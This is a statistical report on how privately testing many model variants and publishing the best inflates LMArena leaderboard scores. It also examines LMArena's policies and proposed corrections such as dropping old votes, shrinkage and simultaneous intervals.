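| 16 | (Anthropic) | 1490 ± 4 | 73,632 | 9–29 |
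| 17 | (Google) | 1489 ± 5 | 33,251 | 9–31 |
| 18 | Muse Spark | 1489 ± 6 | 13,985 | 9–32 |
| 19 | (Anthropic) | 1489 ± 5 | 35,670 | 9–31 |
| 20 | Kimi K3 | 1487 ± 4 | 41,402 | 11–32 |

Eleven of the 19 gaps between adjacent models are zero or one point, and only one is larger than four points. First and tenth place are 29 points apart, so the leader would win about 54% of its battles against the tenth model. Four days later, that gap was 26 points in the newest table from Arena (2026).

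The top was less crowded in spring 2025, when the dispute began. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental led with 1437 points around April 2025, 31 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy from 12 June, first place is 32 points ahead of second and 61 ahead of sixth. In the November 2026 table, first is 23 points ahead of sixth. The comparison is rough because LMArena changed its calculation between these dates, but the same inflation would probably have moved a leading model up fewer places in 2025.

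The steps between one provider's successive flagship models vary much more. Google gained about 40 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro (1445) to Gemini 3 Pro (about 1485), and about 37 more with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Opus models, each in its reasoning mode, rose from 1426 for Opus 4 to 1450, 1474 and 1503 for versions 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 is 2 points below Opus 4.6, Opus 5.5 is 4 points above it, and neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 is in the top 15. Meta's four steps from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder were 2, 2, 4 and 14 points.

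An inflation of 11 points would therefore be a modest part of a generational step at Google but larger than Meta's first three steps combined. It would also be almost half of the whole field's gain since April 2026. Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode ranked first that month, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), and by 22 November the leader was 24 points above that model.

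### Places, win rates and margins

The next table adds 5, 11 or 14 points to one score in the November listing and leaves the others unchanged. The exact formula gives 14 points where LMArena gives 11. Testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each would add about 5 points if their true ratings had a spread of 15. If the new score ties with another model's, the table shows the higher place.

| Original place | Score | With 5 more points | With 11 more | With 14 more |
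|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 1511 | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |
| 10th | 1497 | 7th | 4th | 3rd |
| 20th | 1487 | 14th | 9th | 8th |
| 50th | 1471 | 33rd | 27th | 23rd |

The inflation barely affects what visitors experience. These bonuses raise a model's predicted win rate against an equally good opponent from 50% to 50.7%, 51.6% or 52.0%. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use loses almost nothing by trusting the inflated ranking, but a company that advertises a place in the top five benefits a good deal from the inflation.

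Arena also publishes a version of the leaderboard without ties, and the comparison there is nearly the same. The distance from first to tenth grows from 29 points to 36, but the leader's margin of error also grows, from ±10 to ±13. Judging by the vote counts, about 24% of votes involving the top models are ties, close to the rates assumed in the earlier calculations.

An inflation of 11 or 14 points is larger than any margin in the top 20, but that comparison is unfair, because a model with 3,000 votes would have a margin of about ±12. Both quantities shrink as votes accumulate. For 27 identical variants the inflation is 2.00 noise spreads and the margin is 1.96, so on average the winner's true rating lies at the very bottom of its printed interval, however many votes each variant had before the choice. The interval misses the true rating entirely whenever the luckiest of the 27 errors exceeds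 1.96 noise spreads, and the probability of that is

$$1 - 0.975^{27} \approx 0.50$$

A nominal 95% interval would thus be right only about half the time.

The current ranking rule reduces the effect of inflation on rank in some cases but not others. Nothing suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon's score is inflated, but if 11 of its points were luck, its rank spread without them would run from 1 to about 7 instead of from 1 to 3. Its best possible rank would stay the same because its interval is so wide that no competitor's interval would lie entirely above it.

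Further down the leaderboard, where scores are closer together, inflation shifts both ends of a model's rank spread. A Moonshot model with 3,995 votes has a score of 1485 ± 10 and a rank spread of 9 to 50. Eleven extra points would change the spread to roughly 3 to 29. Readers would still see that the rank is very uncertain, but the range would be wrong. Under the earlier best-rank rule, the model would have moved from 9th to 3rd.

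### A contest with a 10-point handicap

Suppose provider B submits a single model with a true rating of 1210, and all of provider A's variants have a true rating of 1200. Every model gets 3,000 votes, so noise gives each score a standard deviation of 6.34 points. If A submits one variant, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 6.34$, or 8.97. A has to make up 10 points by luck to outscore B, which is 1.11 standard deviations and happens about 13% of the time.

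Now A tests 27 identical variants and publishes the best. On average, the best score is 12.7 points above the true rating, which puts A 2.7 points ahead. The highest of 27 errors varies less than a single error, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The lead therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 6.34^2}$, or 7.1, and A comes out ahead about 65% of the time if we treat the lead as normally distributed.

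We can avoid that approximation. For a given amount of luck $z$ in B's score, measured in noise spreads, A loses only if all 27 of its variants fall short, so

$$P(A \text{ ahead}) = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(z)\, \Phi\!\left(z + \frac{10}{6.34}\right)^{27} dz \approx 0.64$$

With 11 variants, the same integral gives even odds. By testing more, a provider whose models are all worse than its rival's can expect to win this contest more often than not.

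The next table shows how the result changes as votes accumulate. The first row repeats the contest above. The second uses roughly the leader's current vote count, the third uses roughly Gemini 4 Argon's, and the last uses the median for the top 20. One column assumes that A chose a variant after all the votes were in. The last column assumes that A chose after 3,000 votes per variant, and that the winning variant then collected the rest as fresh votes.

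| Votes per model | A submits one | Best of 27, chosen after all the votes | Best of 27, chosen after 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 13% | 64% | 64% |
| 4,300 | 9% | 54% | 43% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 34,000 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The last column is the realistic one for an established model. Giving 27 variants 20,000 votes each would take 540,000 votes, about 6% of all the votes behind the November table. With 20,000 votes in total, only 1.9 of the 12.7 points remain on average, which is too little to overcome a 10-point handicap. That can still raise a model by a place or two where neighbouring models are a point apart.

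New models collect votes fairly quickly. According to Arena, Gemini 4 Argon joined the text leaderboard on 30 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 September. Their vote totals by mid-November work out to roughly 3,000 and 2,000 a week, including any votes cast before listing. At that pace, the inflation from choosing a variant at 3,000 votes would fall by half in one or two weeks and by about five-sixths in six to nine.

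### Direct votes between related models

All the calculations so far use the Bradley–Terry scale, on which a gap of 10 points means the same thing for any two models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for closely related models. They mainly used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of the same model, two sizes from the same generation, two other models from the same laboratory, or unrelated.

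They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier $k$ on the difference between the models' strengths:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(\xi_A - \xi_B)$$

Unrelated pairs have $k = 1$, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The researchers left out ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, and estimated the strengths and multipliers together from the remaining 1.14 million votes. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the strengths predicted (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory.

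Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. A plausible explanation is that similar models give similar answers, so voters decide on the few details that differ. Answers from unrelated models differ in many ways, so the result depends more on the voter's taste.

The size of the effect for versions is uncertain. Related models also tie more often, and when the researchers counted ties as half wins, as the leaderboard does, the multiplier fell from 1.37 to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.23, with an interval that just includes 1. All three estimates are above 1.

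In private testing, the leaderboard therefore tends to understate how clearly visitors would prefer one variant to another in a direct comparison. If two variants have true ratings 20 points apart, Bradley–Terry gives the better one 52.9% of the decisive votes between them. Multiplying that gap by 1.37 raises the share to 53.9%. Private variants never meet in battle, so a provider has to infer the difference from their separate results. If someone estimated the true spread from direct votes between sibling variants and used it in the inflation formulas, the spread would be too large and the estimated inflation too small, because variants earn their leaderboard scores against other models.

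The multiplier neither creates nor measures inflation. Identical variants have a true gap of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 1.37, but the luckiest variant still gets the highest score. Bakshi and colleagues translate the multiplier for versions into a correlation of at least 0.47 between the two models' random appeal in a single vote. Using this figure as the correlation between two variants' rating errors would wrongly cut the estimated inflation by about a quarter, because it describes one voter judging two related answers side by side, whereas different voters judge the private variants in different battles.

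They also found that the outcomes varied more than independent coin tosses with the fitted probabilities would. The variance was 1.71 times the expected amount in the older data and 1.13 times in the newer. If all the excess were noise in the scores, the inflation for 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would be 16.6 points based on the older data or 13.5 based on the newer, instead of 12.7. Part of the excess must come from pairs that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, so 16.6 and 13.5 are probably too high.

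### How much sibling variants differ

No one appears to have published an estimate of the true spread among one provider's candidates for a release. Several sets of sibling models on the public leaderboard give some idea of the range, but none is a set of rejected candidates.

At the low end, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that differ only in numerical precision are rated 1336 and 1334 after more than 40,000 votes each. Anthropic's Opus models are listed both with and without extended reasoning, and the two ratings differ by 12, 2, 4, 7 and 7 points for versions 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. After subtracting the noise, these gaps correspond to a true spread of about 5 points. The same calculation suggests a spread of about 24 points for the two Aya-Vision-32B checkpoints that Cohere tested in 2025, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single pair.

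Amazon's six dated checkpoints of an experimental Nova model scored between 1346 and 1427, with a standard deviation of 34 points. But they span four months, and each later one scored higher than the one before, so a company choosing among them would take the newest. The first two, dated 11 days apart, differ by 2 points, which may be closer to the differences among candidates that exist at the same time.

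The true spread could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 25 points, so we can repeat the contest for a range of values. A's variants are again 10 points worse than B's model on average, A tests 27 of them, and each model gets 3,000 votes.

| True spread of A's variants | Inflation in A's score | True lead of A's published model | Chance that A scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | −10 | 64% |
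| 5 | 9.9 | −3.8 | 79% |
| 10 | 6.8 | +6.9 | 95% |
| 20 | 3.8 | +28.1 | over 99% |

A's chance of finishing first rises with the spread. Above a spread of about 7 points, A's published model is on average truly better than B's, so A usually deserves to finish ahead. The ranking is most misleading when the variants are nearly alike, as different settings of one model seem to be, because A then usually beats B on the leaderboard with a model that visitors like slightly less.

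### Whether scores fall after release

If providers publish variants that scored well partly by luck, those scores should tend to fall as new votes come in. Some scores have fallen, but none of the declines can be confidently attributed to selection.

The Google model that led the leaderboard in June 2025 had 1478 points after 7,343 votes. Two weeks and about 5,000 votes later it had 1477, according to Cherry AI. This stability is very weak evidence against inflation. Even if Google had picked the model from 27 identical variants after 2,000 votes each, most of the inflation would have gone by the first date, and the expected fall between the two dates would have been only 1.7 points.

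In later examples, ratings moved both up and down. A list from Arena, made some time after 2 September 2026, has Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493. By 22 November, Muse Spark had dropped 7 points and Gemini had gained 5. The list contains the best models at each price, so models with lucky scores are more likely to be on it, and some decline would be normal even without private testing.

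Scores also drift for reasons unrelated to luck. In October 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1451 and the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 at 1446, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. In November 2026 they were at 1445 and 1450, so Gemini's 5-point lead had become a 5-point deficit. Gemini already had 54,137 votes in October 2025, so inflation from choosing among 27 variants after 3,000 votes each would have averaged at most 0.7 points by then. The voters, their prompts and LMArena's methods all change over time. In May 2026, for example, LMArena began adding previously uncounted votes from earlier months and warned that scores might shift.

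LMArena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, which could be used to measure the inflation, though its introduction to the dataset includes no such analysis. The test would compare each new model's score at about 3,000 votes with its score at 20,000, then subtract the average change in older models' scores over the same weeks. With 50 new models, the random error in the average change would be a little under one point. If providers typically chose the best of 27 variants, the expected fall would be about 3 points for variants with a true spread of 20 points, and about 11 points for identical variants. Either fall should be detectable, but only LMArena could check whether scores fell further for providers that tested more variants.

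## Ways to remove or correct the inflation

A leaderboard can remove the inflation completely by rating a model only on votes that visitors cast after the provider chose it. LMArena appears to use a weaker fix, adding these votes to the old ones and labeling the score preliminary for a while. Its critics want it to cap private testing and publish every score. Statisticians can also correct a selected score directly, but they need the number of private variants or the losing scores, and LMArena publishes neither.

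### Diluting or dropping the old votes

Suppose a provider picks the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, so the winner's score starts out 14.3 points too high on average. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the later score is roughly an average over all the votes, and only the old ones carry the lucky error. After $f$ fresh votes, the remaining inflation is

$$14.3 \times \frac{3000}{3000 + f}$$

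This is 8.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and 1.4 after 27,000.

If LMArena dropped the old votes instead, the inflation would immediately fall to zero, and nobody would need to know how many variants the provider had tested or how much they differed. The score would be noisier, however, with a noise spread of 7.8 points from 2,000 fresh votes alone, compared with 4.9 points from 5,000 ordinary votes.

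Root-mean-square error, which combines inflation and random error, shows which rule gives the more accurate score. We calculated the errors below, in points, for the best of 50 variants chosen after 3,000 votes each.

| Fresh votes | Old votes kept, identical variants | Old votes kept, true spread of 20 | Old votes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
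| 27,000 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

If the variants are identical, dropping the old votes is more accurate once the winner has about 900 new ones. If their true ratings have a spread of 20 points, keeping the old votes is always more accurate, because selection then inflates them only slightly and they carry a good deal of information. Dropping them still seems the better rule for a ranking, because random error is as likely to hurt a provider as to help it, while leftover inflation always favours whoever tested more variants.

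LMArena could also avoid the wait for fresh votes by showing the provider a score from a random half of each variant's votes, then publishing the chosen variant's score from the other half. For 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points, choosing based on 1,500 votes each instead of 3,000 would lower the expected real gain only from 42.9 points to 41.0. The published score would have no inflation on the first day, though its noise spread would be 9.0 points. LMArena would have to withhold the second half of the votes from the provider until after the choice, including any in the conversation data it shares.

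*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to benchmarks with a fixed set of questions. Its method, SIREN, starts with a frozen list of candidates and a set of questions that weren't used to tune them. It repeatedly splits the questions in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to evaluate the result, and averages over the splits.

### What LMArena's rules require

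In its reply to the critics, LMArena said it planned to mark scores published after 2,000 votes, including private votes, as "provisional" if more than 10 models had been in pre-release testing in parallel. The mark would stay until the model received another 2,000 votes after its release.

That plan would have exempted a provider with ten variants, even though ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each produce 12.0 points of inflation, more than three-quarters of the 15.5 points that 27 produce. For a provider with 27, the plan would have removed the mark while half the inflation was still in the score.

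LMArena's later written policy, in its edition of 8 September 2025, dropped the threshold of 10, so any model that a provider tests anonymously and then releases gets a "preliminary" score. According to Arena, the tag appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September. It now stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy gives no number. If a provider chose among 27 identical variants at the minimum of 1,000 votes each, the winner's score would be 22.0 points too high on the first day.

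The 30 April 2026 edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* adds the ban on stopping tests of public models. Without it, a provider could release several models and withdraw the unlucky ones, which would reintroduce selection after release. This edition also lets a model onto the leaderboard before its official release if visitors can already use it in the site's direct chat and the provider publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. Its score stays preliminary until the release. The policy in force in late 2026 keeps these rules and still sets no limit on the number of private variants.

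None of these editions states whether votes from private testing are eventually removed from the score. They probably stay in, because LMArena argues that continued voting drives the bias towards zero, which suggests that new votes dilute the old ones. When LMArena introduced the tag, it warned that scores might shift after launch but did not mention restarting the count.

In the clearest case of LMArena discarding older votes, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 July 2026 using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The change applied to the code, vision, document and search leaderboards, and LMArena recorded it without giving a reason. The model had been on all four leaderboards since June, so many of the discarded votes were cast after it was listed, and the change was probably not a correction for private testing. But it shows that LMArena can restrict a score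 to votes cast after a given date.

Outsiders could do the same calculation if they had every vote with its date. In an older version of its policy, amended in mid-2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025. In the September version, it promises to share only "portions" of the data.

### Private testing as a paid service

Providers can now pay for private testing, but it is unclear whether they have to. According to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, customers of its evaluation service get detailed results from the community's feedback, representative samples of that feedback and an agreed delivery time. LMArena promises to evaluate all models by the same method, including those "awaiting release". The announcement lists no prices, but it offers flexible pricing to nonprofit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

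Sacra reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, that LMArena's customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, and that laboratories use the service to test unreleased checkpoints. LMArena's policy on unreleased models doesn't mention fees, so free testing may still be available alongside the paid service.

If Sacra is right about the pricing, a provider that tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each has to buy 81,000 votes. The cost gives providers some incentive to test fewer variants, but it would deter a university group much more than Google or Meta, so it could make unequal access worse. The pricing also gives LMArena a financial reason to resist a cap on variants.

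### The critics' proposals

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently, with no option to withdraw it. They also want a public limit on private testing, for example three variants per provider at a time.

A ban on withdrawing variants would achieve little by itself, because a provider could still wait for every test to finish, compare the scores, and release the winner. But the ban would protect the disclosure rule by preventing a provider from withdrawing a weak variant before it had a score to publish.

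Publishing all the scores wouldn't lower the winner's score either, because the votes would be the same. The top score among 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would still be 12.7 points too high, but readers could use the other 26 scores to estimate how much of the lead was luck. The provider would also keep its real gain, since it could still release its best variant. Disclosure would reduce the inflation and the real gain only if the prospect of publishing poor scores persuaded companies to test fewer variants.

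A cap on the number of variants reduces both the inflation and the real gain from testing. With 3,000 votes per variant, going from 27 variants to three lowers the inflation for identical variants from 12.7 points to 5.4. For variants with a true spread of 20 points, it lowers the real gain from 38 points to 16. If the three variants shared the 81,000 votes that 27 would have used, the inflation for identical variants would be 1.8 points. The drawback for visitors is that providers would sometimes release a model that voters like less than one the providers never tested.

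The proposal limits only how many variants a provider can test at a time, which weakens it. Recent top models have collected two or three thousand votes a week, so at a similar pace a batch of three could finish in a week or a week and a half. By testing one batch after another, a provider could test 27 variants in about three months, which is as long as the period in which the critics counted 27 variants from Meta. A limit per released model would be harder to evade, but LMArena would have to decide which variants were candidates for which release.

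LMArena defends confidential testing partly by arguing that it is more open than the alternative, since AI companies try many versions of a model before a release anyway, and testing them on the site gives visitors early access and a say in which one is released. Code names also keep unreleased products secret and prevent a famous brand from swaying the vote. Singh and colleagues agree that there are valid reasons for private testing and that models need anonymity before release, but they see no scientific justification for disclosing scores selectively.

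These arguments support secrecy before a release much better than secrecy afterwards. LMArena could publish the losing scores under neutral labels on the day the winner comes out. Its older policy text allowed it to release data on unlisted models labelled as "anonymous". A company might still object that a rejected variant reveals something about its next product. LMArena could then publish the number of variants and the average and spread of their scores instead, which would reveal less and be enough for a simple correction.

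### Three statistical corrections

Suppose a provider tests five variants with 3,000 votes each, and they score 1186, 1194, 1200, 1208 and 1212. It publishes the highest-scoring one. Each score has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the ordinary 95% interval for the winner runs from 1200 to 1224.

The first correction is shrinkage, which moves the winner's score towards the family average of 1200. The five scores have a variance of 110, while voting luck alone would produce a variance of 40.2. Luck therefore accounts for an estimated 37% of the variance, and the same share of the winner's 12-point lead over the average is probably luck:

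$$1200 + \left(1 - \frac{40.2}{110}\right) \times 12 \approx 1207.6$$

If the true ratings are normally distributed and these estimates of their average and spread are right, the winner's true rating lies between about 1198 and 1218 with 95% probability.

Shrinkage requires every score, or at least their number, average and variance. Five scores are also too few to measure the spread well. A 95% interval for the variance of observed scores runs from about 39 to 909, so luck could account for all of the variance or as little as 4% of it, and the corrected score could be anywhere from 1200 to nearly 1212. LMArena could get a steadier estimate by combining many providers' families.

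The second method, conditional inference, asks how high the winner's score would normally be given that it won. To finish first, it had to beat the runner-up's 1208. If its true rating is $\theta$, the probability of a score of at least 1212, given that it is above 1208, is

$$\frac{1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1212 - \theta}{6.34}\right)}{1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1208 - \theta}{6.34}\right)}$$

The corrected estimate is about 1207, the true rating at which this probability is one half. The 95% interval runs from 1174 to 1224 and contains every $\theta$ for which the probability lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. It extends far downwards because the top two scores were close. A much worse variant would rarely have scored above 1208, but when it did, it would typically have finished only a few points above it. If the runner-up had scored 1190, the correction would have been practically zero and the interval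 almost the same as the ordinary one.

This method doesn't need the number of variants or an assumption about how their true ratings vary. It needs the runner-up's score, and the provider must have chosen the variant with the highest score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) cite *Inference on Winners* by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) as an example of this approach, and note that each way of selecting a winner requires its own derivation. For instance, a company that also weighed cost or speed would need a different formula.

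Simultaneous intervals are the simplest of the three. This method widens all five intervals until there is a 95% chance that they all contain their variants' true ratings. The winner's interval then has at least a 95% chance of containing its true rating, whichever variant wins and whatever the provider's reason for picking it. The margin grows from 1.96 to 2.57 noise spreads.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | What it needs besides the winner's votes |
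|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1212 | 1200–1224 | nothing |
| Shrinkage | 1207.6 | 1198–1218 | number, average and variance of all the scores |
| Conditional inference | 1207.2 | 1174–1224 | the runner-up's score and the selection rule |
| Simultaneous intervals | 1212 | 1196–1228 | the number of variants |

For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, simultaneous intervals would widen the winner's margin of error from ±12 points to about ±20. The score would stay at 1212, so the order of a table sorted by score wouldn't change. This is the only one of these corrections that LMArena could make possible by disclosing a single number.

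### Corrections for existing leaderboards

Xu and colleagues have applied a fourth method to 14 benchmarks that score models on fixed sets of tasks. They draw a random sample of the tasks, rerank the models on it and measure how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess and scale it down to allow for the smaller sample.

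The bootstrap samples have to be smaller than the full set. If two models are equally good and one is ahead by luck, full-sized samples tend to reproduce that lead, so an ordinary bootstrap underestimates how easily the other could have won. Smaller samples are noisier, and the noise outweighs such accidental leads.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The method lowers their scores by 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. To test the method, the researchers ranked models on half the tasks of each benchmark and checked the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The researchers warn that the method can overcorrect when the real differences between models are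 about as large as the noise.

Their correction covers only selection among the models on the list, so it cannot account for variants that a company tested and never submitted. Xu and colleagues name selective reporting as a possible source of further bias. LMArena has the records of every variant, so it could adapt the method to private testing by resampling votes instead of tasks.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) addresses the case where outsiders know neither how many variants a provider tested nor how the losing ones scored. Yang and Chen start with a model's lead over a fixed rival and calculate how many hidden variants the provider could have tested before that lead stopped being convincing evidence that any of its variants was better than the rival. They don't try to guess how many were actually tested.

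For a single submission, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, the most cautious correction, which holds however the variants' errors are related, raises this to 2.90. A smaller lead can be enough when the errors tend to rise and fall together, because the provider then gains less by picking the highest-scoring variant. In Yang and Chen's example, a lead of 2.31 is enough if the scores of every pair of variants have a correlation of at least 0.86.

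On benchmarks with fixed questions, sibling models' errors can be highly correlated because the models tend to fail on the same questions. Private variants on Chatbot Arena have nearly independent errors, but their leads over a rival are still correlated because any error in the rival's score affects all of them. If the rival's score is as noisy as the variants', Yang and Chen's threshold for the lead is 2.73 standard errors. With 3,000 votes for every model, this raises the lead a provider needs to show from about 15 points to about 24.

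Few published leads are large enough for this correction to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six fixed tests. Only three leads passed even the uncorrected test. One of these, the top model's lead, would still pass after correction for 13 to 17 hidden variants under the two main assumptions about correlation, but not for 27.

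The November 2026 table for Chatbot Arena looks much the same. Judging by the printed margins, only one of the 19 gaps between neighbours in the top 20 exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder are 11 points apart, or roughly 2.8 standard errors. That gap would just pass the test for 27 hidden variants, but the published figures are rounded, so the result is uncertain. The test is stricter than necessary for a model that has collected most of its votes since its release.

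Yang and Chen recommend that operators ask providers for the number of candidates and for a record showing that the list was final before they received any feedback from the benchmark. The number alone isn't enough, because their guarantee covers only a list fixed in advance. If a provider tests three variants, then trains a fourth on visitors' conversations with them and tests that too, its list was not fixed in advance. This is probably common, since LMArena shares such conversations with providers. Fresh votes remain reliable even then, because visitors cast them too late to influence any of the provider's decisions.
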